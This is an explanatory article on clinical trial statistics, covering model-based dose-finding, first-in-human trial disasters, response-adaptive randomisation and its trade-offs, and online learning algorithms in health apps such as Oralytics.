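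Part of the model's advantage came from its smaller groups. The model-based versions treated two patients at each dose until the first toxicity, while the 3+3 rule treated three. When James and colleagues reran one skeleton with groups of three, that version treated 17 patients, five of them at the toxic dose, almost the same as the 3+3 rule.

A single replay also can't show how often a design goes wrong, so the same team simulated 1,000 trials for each of eight risk curves, four of them based on real drugs (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2021, *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*). The 3+3 rule found the right dose in 50% of trials, and the model did so in 54% to 64%, depending on the skeleton. But the model set the dose too high in 14% to 31% of trials, compared with 5% for the 3+3 rule. On the AZD3514 curve, only two of the six skeletons beat the rule. The model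 therefore finds the right dose more often, but it would also overdose more patients in the next trial unless the team added a safeguard such as overdose control.

The model's advantage over the 3+3 rule can disappear when there are few doses. Hinsley (2019), in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with three doses and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 rule picked the right dose 45.7% of the time on average. The model picked it between 36.1% and 49.3% of the time, depending on the prior and the group size. With one prior, its accuracy ranged from 9.7% to 81.2% across the six sets of true risks. With so few patients, the data can't correct a bad prior. Hinsley concludes that the model isn't more efficient in this setting unless the trial is larger.

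### When the evidence before the trial is wrong

These designs all assume that the first dose is safe and that any harm appears before the next people are treated. Those assumptions failed in two trials in healthy volunteers.

In London in March 2006, six men received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, within about an hour of one another. The dose was about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. All six soon had failing organs and needed intensive care, though all survived. Human immune cells reacted to the antibody in a way that the monkeys' cells had not. The animal results acted as a misspecified prior, and the usual safety margin did not protect the men because it depends on a drug having the same effect in people as in animals, only at a different dose.

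In January 2016, a group of volunteers in Rennes, France, took 50 mg a day of BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller. Earlier volunteers had taken smaller repeated doses and larger single doses without serious harm, but this evidence was misleading. One man in the new group fell ill on the fifth day and later died, and several others developed neurological symptoms.

The main safeguard against such disasters is staggered dosing, also known as sentinel dosing. One volunteer takes the new dose first, and the others wait until doctors have seen how that person reacts. Wheeler and colleagues note that, since the two disasters, trials that give two or more people the same dose must have measures for monitoring them, and that regulators may require safety data from the first person before the rest of the group starts. The European Medicines Agency issued guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007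 and revised it after the Rennes trial. The agency also tells companies to consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people when they set the first dose, as well as the largest dose that animals tolerated.

Staggering helps more when harm appears quickly. A one-day wait would have spared five of the six men in London, who fell ill within hours. In Rennes, protecting the other volunteers would have taken a wait of at least five days. But waiting two weeks at each of ten dose levels would add nearly five months to a trial, a delay that matters more to cancer patients than to healthy volunteers.

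### When the highest tolerable dose is the wrong goal

The search for the maximum tolerated dose comes from chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells, so a higher dose usually kills more of the tumour. Many newer drugs work differently. Once a targeted drug has blocked nearly all of its target, a higher dose may add only side effects. According to *Drug Development in Non-Oncogene-Addicted Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, phase I trials of immunotherapy usually can't find a maximum tolerated dose, because for most of these drugs neither benefit nor toxicity rises much with the dose.

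Suppose three doses of a drug shrink tumours in 30%, 45% and 46% of patients, and cause dose-limiting toxicities in 5%, 15% and 30%. With a toxicity limit of 33%, every design described so far aims for the third dose, which doubles the toxicity of the second for one extra percentage point of benefit. If benefit and toxicity are independent, the chance of benefit without toxicity is about 29%, 38% and 32%, so the second dose is best by that measure. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, calls designs that use only toxicity data "structurally incapable" of finding the best dose. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because these designs don't use data on benefit.

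The usual definition of toxicity, which counts only severe reactions in the first few weeks, also misses harms that build up. Patients may take a targeted drug for months or years, and constant mild diarrhoea can make them stop. Companies have nevertheless kept using the old approach. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* examined five approved targeted drugs. Developers had used the 3+3 rule for all five and had taken the maximum tolerated dose into the next trial for four.

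High doses may still be justified. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that most tumour responses occur at between 80% and 120% of the maximum tolerated dose. James and colleagues report that patients in a cancer trial that let them pick their own dose chose the highest one, even when they knew it was riskier. A dying patient may reasonably accept more toxicity for a small extra chance of benefit. That is a reason to measure both, because a trial that measures only toxicity can't show whether the higher dose offers that extra chance.

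The FDA began Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose cancer doses, and followed it with nonbinding guidance in August 2024. As Mukherjee and Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, describe it, the FDA now recommends that companies

- compare two or more doses before choosing one, preferably by assigning patients to them at random;
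- measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and what it does there, as well as tumour response;
- track mild and late side effects, interrupted treatment and patients' own reports.

The guidance also suggests backfilling, which *BE-BOIN* describes as adding patients to lower doses that the trial has already moved past. This gives the team more data on doses that might be good enough, although the added patients may benefit less than they would from a higher dose.

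These comparisons are usually too small to detect modest differences in benefit. With 30 patients on each dose and a true response rate of 45% on both, the observed rates would differ by at least ten percentage points about half the time. Riviere and colleagues note that the FDA doesn't expect this stage to have enough statistical power to prove that one dose works better. A team can learn that a lower dose is much easier to tolerate, but it often has to guess how much benefit, if any, patients would lose.

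Practice has started to change. A 2025 review by Bhamidipati and colleagues covered 367 phase I cancer trials from 2021 to 2024. OncoDaily's *Vivek Subbiah*, which carries a post by a co-author of the review, reports that the share of trials with Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%, and that 30% of trials included plans to optimise the dose. In Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025), Bhamidipati says the share of protocols with such plans rose from under 20% in 2021 to the vast majority in 2024. The dose-optimisation figures are hard to reconcile unless the 30% is an average over all four years and few of the trials were recent.

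Statistical research has moved more slowly than the FDA's advice. Riviere and colleagues found 491 papers that proposed new dose-finding designs between 1990 and 2025, including some based on bandit methods and reinforcement learning. About 59% of the designs still base the dose on toxicity alone, and only four designs use patients' own reports of how they feel.

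## Should a trial steer patients toward the treatment that looks better?

Dose-finding trials show how much of a drug people can take, but not whether it works better than the standard treatment. To find that out, most trials assign patients at random with fixed odds, usually one to one. Response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) instead uses the results so far to change the odds during the trial, making later patients more likely to get the treatment that is doing better. Thompson sampling is the oldest version. Statisticians still disagree sharply about whether trials should use RAR. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) quotes a critic who advises "Just Say No", and supporters who think the best versions often beat equal odds on both efficiency and ethics.

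### How the odds change

Suppose the hospital with treatments A and B, which work for 60% and 70% of patients, plans a trial of 400 people.

1. The first 100 patients get A or B with equal odds. This "burn-in" stops a handful of early results from swinging the odds.
2. Statisticians carry out an interim analysis, which means they look at the results while the trial is still running. If A has worked for 30 of 50 patients and B for 35 of 50, the posterior probability that B is better is about 85%, starting from flat priors.
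3. They set new odds. Thompson sampling would give each of the next patients an 85% chance of getting B.
4. They apply limits, for example that neither treatment's share may fall below 10%.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 after each further group of patients.

Many trials soften step 3. If p is the posterior probability that B is better, a formula from the statisticians Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen sets the chance of getting B at

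pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)

Setting c to 1 gives Thompson sampling, and setting it to 0 keeps the odds equal. With c at ½, the 85% becomes 70%. Another option is to raise c steadily from 0 to ½ over the trial, which gives 55% at this point in the trial.

Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, reviewed 65 trials that planned to use this method. Of these, 88% planned a burn-in, typically covering a fifth of the patients, and about half limited the allocation odds. The typical trial could observe its main outcome within 56 days, which matters because the method can't help anyone if the results arrive after the last patient has joined.

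### The ECMO trial

The best-known use of RAR, and one of the first, was a trial reported in 1985 in newborns with failing lungs. It compared conventional treatment with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The team assigned each baby by, in effect, drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back. The urn began with one ball for each treatment. Each survival added a ball for the treatment the baby had received, and each death added a ball for the other.

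The first baby got ECMO and survived, which made the odds two to one that the next baby would get ECMO. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised those odds to three to one. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived, bringing the final count to 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and none out of one on conventional treatment.

Many doctors were unpersuaded, because one death is very little evidence of how babies fare on conventional treatment. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for the survival rate runs from 1% to 84%. That baby may also have been sicker than the others. And if the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve babies was going to die on either, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one given conventional treatment, which is higher than the 1 in 20 usually allowed as the standard of proof.

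So doctors ran a second trial, which began with fixed odds, and four of the ten babies who got conventional treatment in it died. The first trial was designed to spare babies the worse treatment, but it didn't settle which treatment was worse, so more babies received that treatment in the second trial. Robertson and colleagues say the controversy is a major reason trials rarely used RAR for the next twenty years. They also object to judging every version of RAR by the first ECMO trial. That trial had no burn-in and no limits, while most modern RAR trials have at least one of the two.

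### Benefit against proof

Later simulations measured the trade-off that the ECMO trial exposed. Villar and colleagues simulated a 148-patient trial in which the control treatment worked for 30% of patients and the new one for 50%. Smith and Villar simulated a 116-patient trial with a continuous outcome, such as a blood measurement. In the table, power is the probability that the trial detects the difference, and "softened Thompson" is Thall and Wathen's formula with c rising to ½.

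| Trial | Rule | Power | Patients on the better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 patients | Equal odds | 81% | 50% |
| | Softened Thompson | 80% | 69% |
| | Gittins index | 36% | 86% |
| 116 patients | Equal odds | 90% | 50% |
| | Softened Thompson | 87% | 73% |
| | Gittins index | 24% | 88% |

In the first trial, the Gittins rule produced about 70 successes, compared with 59 under equal odds and a maximum of 74. Softened Thompson sampling got about half that gain and lost hardly any power, but its false-positive rate was 6.6% instead of 5.2%.

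Whether 11 extra successes are worth the lost power depends on what happens after the trial. Suppose doctors adopt the new treatment only if the trial proves it better. The Gittins rule makes them 45 percentage points more likely to miss it, and each later patient who misses it loses a fifth of a success on average. These losses cancel out the 11 successes after about 120 later patients, so for a common disease the rule would do far more harm than good. But if doctors adopted whichever treatment looked better at the end of the trial, as in Colton's patient-horizon model, the low power would matter much less. The Gittins rule abandoned the better treatment in only 0.35% of these simulated trials, although it usually didn't gather enough evidence to prove that treatment better.

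Most of the missing evidence is about the weaker treatment. The uncertainty in the difference between two success rates is roughly

√( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ )

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of patients on each treatment. With 74 on each, this is 7.9 percentage points, and the true gap of 20 points stands out clearly. The Gittins rule put about 19 patients on the control and 129 on the new treatment, which raises the uncertainty to 11.4 points. The small group dominates the sum, so the extra patients on the new treatment barely help. That split alone would cut power from 81% to about 54%. The rest of the loss comes from the way the rule works, because the split varies from trial to trial and depends on the results themselves.

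Robertson and colleagues point out that some versions of RAR lose no power. One aims to have as few failures as possible for a given level of power, and its target share for treatment B is

√p_B / (√p_A + √p_B)

For the hospital this comes to 52%, which is very little steering. In their own simulation, with success rates of 25% and 35% and 654 patients, equal odds produced 196 successes, a rule based on this target produced 199, and Thompson sampling produced 220. Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 229. With two treatments, then, a trial has to give up some power to help many of its patients.

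Steering can also send more patients to the worse treatment. With the same success rates but only 200 patients, Thompson sampling assigned over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one in 14% of simulated trials. Tossing a coin for each patient did so in 7%. With 654 patients, a proportionally equal imbalance occurred in only 4% of trials under Thompson sampling. The risk falls quickly as the difference between the treatments grows.

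### Biased averages

In an ordinary trial, a treatment's average result is an unbiased estimate of its true effect. Under RAR, that average can be biased. This would happen, for example, if a treatment worked for half of patients and doctors gave it to a second patient only if the first recovered.

- Half the time the first patient doesn't recover, and the recorded success rate is 0%.
- A quarter of the time both recover, and it is 100%.
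- A quarter of the time only the first recovers, and it is 50%.

The average recorded rate is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. This is the same asymmetry that makes bandit rules abandon good treatments: only the unlucky estimates go uncorrected. For success-or-failure outcomes in a trial that doesn't stop early, the general formula is

bias = −Cov(N, p̂) / E(N)

where p̂ is the recorded success rate and N is the number of patients who got the treatment. A treatment that gets more patients when it looks good has a positive covariance, so its recorded rate is too low on average. The bias is usually largest for the weaker treatment, which can make the better one look better than it is. For milder versions of RAR it tends to be small.

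It can also increase false positives. When Smith and Villar simulated two identical treatments under the Gittins rule, the new one came out better on the usual test 11% of the time instead of 5%. They restored the 5% rate by raising the test's cutoff from 1.645 to 1.95 standard errors. The 24% power in the table already includes that correction.

### Drift

A trial may last for years, during which its patients or their general care can change. Suppose A and B are equally good. In the first half of a trial, 100 patients are split evenly and about 40% recover. By chance, B has a small lead, so the odds of assignment shift toward it and 90 of the next 100 patients get B. Meanwhile hospital care has improved, and 60% of these later patients recover whichever treatment they get. Even without B's early lead, A has about 26 recoveries in 60 patients (43%) and B has 74 in 140 (53%). The ten-point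 difference arises only because a larger share of B's patients came late. Under fixed odds, both groups would have had the same mix of early and late patients.

Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of this problem with 100 patients and two identical treatments. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, the false-positive rate of a randomised version of the Gittins rule rose from 5% to almost 25%. The rate for Thall and Wathen's rule rose from about 9% to almost 15%, and the rate for the rule that preserves power stayed just above 5%. A change in success rate that large is unusual, and smaller ones increased false positives less. But an epidemic can easily cause one, because the virus, the patients and the care all change within months, and epidemics are also when people most want to use RAR.

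### Repairs and what they cost

The most effective fix is to reserve a set share of patients for the control group. Villar and colleagues tested this in a simulated trial of 423 patients with a control and three new treatments, only one of which worked better than the control. They assigned one patient in four to the control and used the Gittins rule to divide the rest among the new treatments.

| Rule | Power | Successes |
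|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 81% | 148 |
| Gittins index | 43% | 198 |
| Gittins index with a protected control | 93% | 182 |

Power was higher than under equal odds because the comparison that mattered was between a full control group and an unusually large treatment group. There were 16 fewer successes than under the unrestricted Gittins rule. The fix requires several new treatments, because in a trial with only two groups, holding the control group at half the patients also holds the treatment group at half.

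To correct for drift, statisticians can compare each patient only with others who joined in the same period. This removes the false difference in the example above, since A and B have equal recovery rates within each half. But only ten patients got A in the second half, so the trial needs more people to reach a conclusion. Including a time trend in the analysis also reduces statistical power, and it works only if the assumed trend has the right shape.

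A re-randomisation test protects against drift that nobody has noticed. It keeps every patient's outcome fixed and reruns the assignment rule thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one. In the ECMO trial, rerunning the urn would assign the baby who died, and no other, to conventional treatment 1 time in 26. The simpler calculation gave 1 in 12, so only the re-randomisation result meets the 1 in 20 standard for statistical significance. Re-randomisation tests are often much less likely than standard tests to detect a real difference, especially when the assignment odds vary widely.

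Barnett, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Statistical Test for Treatment Differences in Clinical Trials*, recover power by testing the odds of assigning patients to each treatment instead of the outcomes. They count how many times the rule favoured the new treatment. If the treatments were equal, the rule would favour the new one all ten times in only 4.3% of trials with 20 patients who join in ten pairs. A trial that declares success only after ten out of ten therefore keeps false positives below 5%. In simulations, the power was close to that of a standard test in a trial with equal odds. But the count doesn't estimate how much better a treatment is, which doctors need to know when they weigh its benefit against its side effects.

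### Should RECOVERY have used it?

RECOVERY, a British trial that began in March 2020, tested several treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. It assigned patients at random with fixed odds, putting two on standard care for each one on a given drug. Within three months it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the patients who got it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% on standard care.

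In *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*, Sirkis, Jones and Bowden (2022) simulated the trial using its observed death rates. They gave patients an equal chance of getting each treatment for the first 34 days, because deaths within 28 days take that long to count. They then updated the chances every week, keeping them between 10% and 90%. By the first update, 2,720 of the 6,400 patients had joined.

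| Odds, dexamethasone against standard care | Deaths in 6,400 patients | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one to two | 1,583 | 65% |
| Fixed, one to one | 1,556 | 68% |
| Adaptive | about 1,528 | 66–67% |

Adaptive odds prevented about 55 deaths compared with the odds RECOVERY used, but about half of that gain came from dropping the two-to-one split, which needs no adaptation. Setting the odds separately for patients on ventilators, on oxygen and on neither raised the number of deaths prevented to 69. Dexamethasone helped ventilated patients most, and patients who needed no oxygen seemed to do slightly worse on it.

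It made sense for RECOVERY to have a large standard-care group, because several drugs were compared against it at once. The more realistic simulation therefore has four groups and 9,600 patients. In it, adaptive odds prevented only about 20 deaths but raised the power to detect dexamethasone's benefit from 55% to 58–60%. For lopinavir, an antiviral whose small apparent benefit the simulation treated as real, power fell from 9.6% to 6.5–7.9%.

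Sirkis and colleagues conclude that future trials should consider RAR. Their results support that for trials of several drugs, but they don't show that RECOVERY should have used it. The simulation had no drift, although the patients, the virus and the care were all changing during the real trial. It also assumed that an adaptive trial would start as quickly as RECOVERY did. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient nine days after the first draft of its plan, and RAR would have required a central system for changing the odds and prompt reports from overstretched hospitals. Sirkis and colleagues cite an estimate that dexamethasone saved a million lives worldwide. If that is right, even a short delay in the result could have led to far more deaths than the 20 to 69 that RAR might have prevented within the trial.

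### What happened in real trials

The trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed give the best picture of RAR in practice. The 36 completed trials with enough information enrolled on average 22% fewer patients than planned, and the median reduction was 17%. One trial closed after recruiting four people with a rare condition, 92% below its planned number, and without it the average reduction would be about 19%.

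RAR probably didn't produce most of this saving. Over 85% of the 65 trials had other planned adaptations, most often rules for stopping early if a treatment was clearly working or clearly wasn't. A stopping rule can end a trial, which changing the odds can't do by itself, and a trial with equal odds can use the same rule. The review compares each trial with its own planned size, not with an equal-odds trial that could also stop early. RAR may have contributed in trials with several treatments, where it can help identify the best one sooner. Robertson and colleagues cite two simulation studies in which RAR had more power than designs that drop failing treatments at set stages, provided that only one treatment worked. They say it is still unclear how the two approaches compare in general.

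The review also reports that no trial gave more patients the least effective treatment. That is encouraging, but only 14 of the 64 published sets of results allowed the comparison. In most of the others it didn't apply, often because no treatment had worked or the trial had stopped early. Half of the 64 didn't report how the odds had changed over time, and another 14 were unclear about it. Without that information, outsiders can't check for drift, and none of the 37 ordinary trials with results had allowed for drift in the analysis. (The other 27 sets of results came from platform trials, which add and drop treatments as they go, and eight of those had.)

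### Is it fairer to patients?

Doctors who randomise patients usually justify it by equipoise, or real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, because then they aren't knowingly giving any patient the worse one. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, argues that RAR fits badly with a strict version of this idea. Once the odds of getting B reach 85%, the trial's rule implies that B is probably better, yet 15% of patients still get A. The statistician Richard Royall concluded that a doctor who puts the patient first must therefore give the next patient B instead of randomising.

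The philosopher Alex London replies that equipoise depends on the medical community as a whole. Interim results that favour B may persuade some experts while others still recommend A. As long as a reasonable expert could prescribe A, assigning patients to it isn't wrong, whatever the odds of assignment. London suggests thinking of the odds of getting B as the chance that a patient would meet a doctor who prefers B, which rises as evidence persuades more doctors. Sim accepts that this removes most of the conflict. But the argument also weakens the usual case for RAR, because if A is still an acceptable treatment, patients in a trial with equal odds aren't wronged either.

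Evidence can be strong enough to change patients' odds of getting each treatment but too weak to stop the trial, because the two decisions need different amounts of evidence. An 85% probability that B is better is a reason to lean towards B, but choosing B on that evidence will be wrong about one time in seven, which is too often for a decision that settles the treatment of everyone who comes later. Sim wants a principled line between the two levels of evidence. Any such line is partly a matter of choice, but so is the 1 in 20 standard that ordinary trials use.

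The deeper disagreement is about what doctors owe to patients in the trial and to those who come later. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, says that treating a trial patient well matters as much as treating a later one well. He thinks researchers who avoid looking at interim results so that they can keep randomising equally are dodging an ethical question. (His company, Berry Consultants, designs adaptive trials.) But if everyone counts equally, the right design depends on the patient horizon, meaning how many people there are to treat. Berry grants that a large trial with fixed odds may be roughly right for coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 Americans a year, but he considers any randomising unethical for Tay–Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 American newborns a year.

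Sim objects that RAR doesn't serve the individual patient, since at best it improves the average. A trial with unequal groups needs more patients for the same power, so putting a smaller share on the worse treatment can mean that either more or fewer people receive it. In the trial of 148 patients, equal odds put 74 on the worse treatment. If a trial could keep to the Gittins rule's average split from the start, it would need about 310 patients for the same power, but would put only about 40 on the worse treatment. A real trial doesn't know which treatment to favor at first and sometimes favors the wrong one, which removes some or all of that advantage. The larger trial would also take twice as long, while patients outside it wait for the answer.

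Some critics complain that RAR is unfair to early participants. The first patients have even odds of getting the better treatment, while the last may have a 90% chance because of the first patients' results. The statistician Christopher Palmer answers that medicine always treats tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim objects that in a trial the researchers create the difference and have to justify it. A better answer is that the early patients are no worse off than in an ordinary trial, where they would also have had even odds. The complaint has more force if people can choose when to join, because those who are well enough could wait for better odds and the sickest couldn't.

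Consent is harder to defend. Many patients already misunderstand ordinary randomisation, thinking a doctor chose their treatment to suit them. Defenders of RAR argue that it brings the trial closer to what those patients believe, since later participants are more likely to get the better treatment. Sim replies that assignment is still a lottery that ignores the patient's own needs, and that hearing about "better odds" could strengthen the misunderstanding. Researchers must also decide whether to tell patients the current odds. Telling them reveals the interim results, and patients who learn that they got the less favoured treatment may drop out, which would bias the comparison. Keeping the odds secret withholds information many people would want before agreeing. Researchers could explain the rule in advance and say that the current odds will stay confidential. This is honest, but patients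 would have to accept more uncertainty than with a coin toss.

### The draft international guideline

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common standards that drug regulators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere adopt. On 25 June 2025 it endorsed a draft guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), also known as E20, and opened it for public comment, with a European deadline of 30 November 2025. The guideline was apparently still a draft in August 2026, when the European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still carried a request for input.

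E20 covers confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that companies rely on for approval. It allows companies to change a trial's design based on interim results if they planned the changes in advance. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, E20's main principles include controlling false positives, estimating appropriately how well a treatment works, and protecting the trial's integrity. RAR makes all three harder, because drift can raise the false-positive rate, the averages can be biased, and staff who see the odds change can guess which treatment is ahead.

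The draft also expects companies to justify choosing an adaptive design. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups objected because a conventional design seems to need less justification. The objection is fair for simple adaptations such as early stopping, which trials have used for decades. It is weaker for RAR in a two-group trial of a treatment for a common disease, where giving patients equal odds of either treatment, with a stopping rule, is usually better.

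## Can treatment software learn from the patients it treats?

Treatment software may make hundreds of decisions about the same person and can keep learning for as long as people use it, whereas a trial of two drugs usually involves one decision per patient and then ends. The software can learn in three ways.

- **Learning from past records.** A computer works out a policy from the records of earlier patients. The policy stays fixed in use, so the software never explores on a patient.
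- **Learning online across patients.** The software updates its policy while people are using it, and one person's results change what others receive.
- **Adapting to one patient with a fixed model.** The software adjusts to a person's own readings by rules that never change. What it picks up about one person has no effect on the next.

The iLet, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023, works in the third way. It starts from the wearer's weight and adjusts doses to their glucose readings. In the Bionic Pancreas Research Group's 13-week trial, reported in 2022, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among people using the pump and didn't change in the comparison group. The pump's rules for adjusting doses are fixed, so engineers can test them before anyone wears it. They can't test a policy as thoroughly if it will keep changing during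 use, and researchers have mostly tried online learning in phone apps.

### How Oralytics works

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Participants get an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day, an hour before they usually brush, the software decides whether to send a prompt. If it sends too many, people stop paying attention. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each took part for 70 days, so the software made 140 decisions per person and about 11,000 in all.

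The reward is the number of seconds of good brushing, adjusted for the estimated effect of a prompt on later behaviour. With this adjustment, a contextual bandit can take some account of the future without learning a full MDP, which would need far more data. The software predicts the benefit of a prompt as

β₀ + β₁ · evening + β₂ · brushing + β₃ · prompts + β₄ · app

Here "evening" is 1 or 0, "brushing" and "prompts" are averages over the past week on a scale from −1 to 1, and "app" is 1 if the person opened the app the day before.

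Each β has a normal prior. The prior for β₄ has a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 56, and the others have means of zero. Before any data come in, a prompt has a 50% chance of helping someone in the evening who has brushed badly all week, had few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. If they did open the app, the chance is 78%. In other words, the designers expected prompts to work better on people who were already using the app. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, they could draw on an earlier study of 32 people's brushing over 28 days, and on advice from dental and behavioural experts.

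The system then runs as follows.

1. Every morning it collects the latest toothbrush and app data and works out each person's current situation.
2. It calculates the odds of sending a prompt, using a version of Thompson sampling, and draws at random whether to send one.
3. It does this for every remaining decision in the person's 70 days, so the phone always holds a complete schedule.
4. Every Sunday it updates the posterior with everyone's results, and uses the new posterior for the whole of the next week.

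Pooling everyone's data in step 4 makes up for how little each person supplies. The designers assumed that a single brushing result varies by about 62 seconds for reasons unrelated to the prompt. If one person got 70 prompts in 140 decisions, the estimated effect of a prompt would have a standard error of about 10.5 seconds, too large to reliably detect a real benefit of five seconds. With 72 people's data, the standard error is about 1.2 seconds. But people who respond differently all get the same policy. In simulations based on the trial, pooling raised average brushing from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds compared with learning separately for each person. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, although such a small gain is unlikely to affect dental health.

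### Limits on the odds

If prompts make no difference, the probability of sending one never settles under plain Thompson sampling, and it may drift to 90% in one run of a trial and 10% in another. Oralytics replaces the sharp cutoff between benefit and harm with a smooth S-shaped curve, so a tiny benefit and a tiny harm lead to nearly the same probability.

The chance of sending a prompt also stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. If these were 20% and 80%, someone whom prompts never help would still get about 28 of them in 140 decisions. But the software would keep collecting evidence about both prompting and not prompting, so it could detect changes in how people respond.

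Researchers can also use the data afterwards to estimate how a different policy would have performed. They weight each result by one over the probability of the choice that led to it. A choice with a 1% probability gets a weight of 100, so one lucky result can dominate the estimate. With a 20% minimum probability, no weight exceeds 5. Gazi and colleagues describe the same limits in HeartSteps, an exercise app, and say the limits probably reduced the short-term reward.

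### Fallbacks and monitoring

Before the trial began, the Oralytics team wrote fallback procedures, which take over when something breaks.

- If the phone can't get a new schedule, it uses the last one it received.
- If the software can't build a schedule, it sends each prompt with a probability of 50%.
- If data are missing or garbled, the software stores what it has but leaves it out of the weekly update.

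The trial needed all three fallbacks. The learning software went down for two days in November and two in January. On each of those days, 23 or 24 people got prompts from the schedules on their phones instead. Those four days account for 94 of the 109 participant-days (one person for one day) on which a fallback operated.

In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) sort faults into three levels. Red faults spoil people's experience or the data, yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green faults only need documenting. The checks for red faults included whether anyone got an unreasonable number of prompts and whether the odds of sending one went outside their limits. Neither problem turned up in Oralytics or in MiWaves, an app meant to help 122 people aged 18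 to 25 use less cannabis.

Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The central server hadn't waited long enough for the schedules and had sent out blank ones. Trella and colleagues class this as green, apparently because the fault lay outside the learning algorithm, although participants went without prompts. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning software still counted them as active. The two lists no longer matched, so one participant got the decision meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day. A misdirected motivational message does little harm, but the same error in software that sets insulin doses could kill someone.

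Riskier treatments would also need safer fallbacks. A coin toss is a reasonable fallback for a reminder, but a drug would need one that doctors already know is safe, like the prior policy in SOOPER.

Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend finalizing the whole learning procedure before a trial starts, so that the trial tests something other researchers can repeat. The software still updates its learned values every week, but it uses the same rule throughout. Keeping the procedure unchanged isn't always possible. During the MiWaves trial, the developers found and corrected a bug that gave the algorithm the wrong time of day. They gave the corrected software a new version number so that analysts can tell which decisions came before the correction.

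### Did Oralytics learn anything?

With results this noisy, software can seem to have learned something when it has only responded to chance variation. Trella and colleagues checked for this by re-sampling, using data from 72 participants (an engineering fault had ruined the records of the other seven). After each weekly update, they tracked the predicted benefit of a prompt in a given situation, divided by its standard deviation.

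1. They fitted a model of each participant's brushing to the trial data.
2. They altered the models so that, in the situation being tested, a prompt had no effect on average.
3. They ran the learning algorithm on these simulated participants 500 times.
4. They compared the real trial with the 500 simulated ones. If the real prediction moved well away from the simulated ones, luck was an unlikely explanation.

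They tested 16 situations and highlight three. The software learned that prompts help in the evening among people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that prompts don't help in the morning among people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. The evidence for both findings looks real, and in the second case it outweighed the prior, which had given an 82% chance that a prompt would help.

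The third situation is a morning prompt to someone who brushes poorly, has been prompted 45% of the time and hasn't opened the app. The predicted benefit rose during the trial, but it rose in much the same way in simulations where prompts had no effect, so the rise alone doesn't show that the software learned anything.

This is fair evidence that the software learned something in some situations. But the 16 situations share the same five coefficients, so they aren't 16 separate tests. The simulation also assumed that prompts could never make people brush worse, though they might if they irritated people. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Oralytics improved anyone's brushing. Participants had plenty of room to improve, since the toothbrushes recorded no brushing at 48% of decision times. When people did brush, they averaged 131 seconds, slightly more than the recommended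 two minutes.

A second trial should answer that question. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists a planned enrolment of 230 adults from three groups of clinics in California. After two weeks of practice with the toothbrush, half get ordinary instructions for 19 weeks and the other half also get the app. Decentrialz's copy lists a start date of January 2026 and an end date of September 2027, and neither copy shows results. Even a clear success wouldn't show that the app's learning helped, because the app group also gets educational material and small incentives. Testing the effect of learning would require a third group whose prompts were sent with a fixed probability.

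### HeartSteps: explore first, then learn

HeartSteps sends people walking suggestions, and its developers ran a trial to gather the knowledge its learning algorithm would start from. According to Gazi and colleagues, the first version didn't learn. At each decision time it sent healthy but inactive adults an activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 60%, then counted their steps over the next 30 minutes. Because the probability didn't depend on the weather, the time of day or the person's recent activity, the developers could fairly compare the times with and without a suggestion. They used the results to set priors, to choose which facts about a person the algorithm should consider, and to build simulated users for testing.

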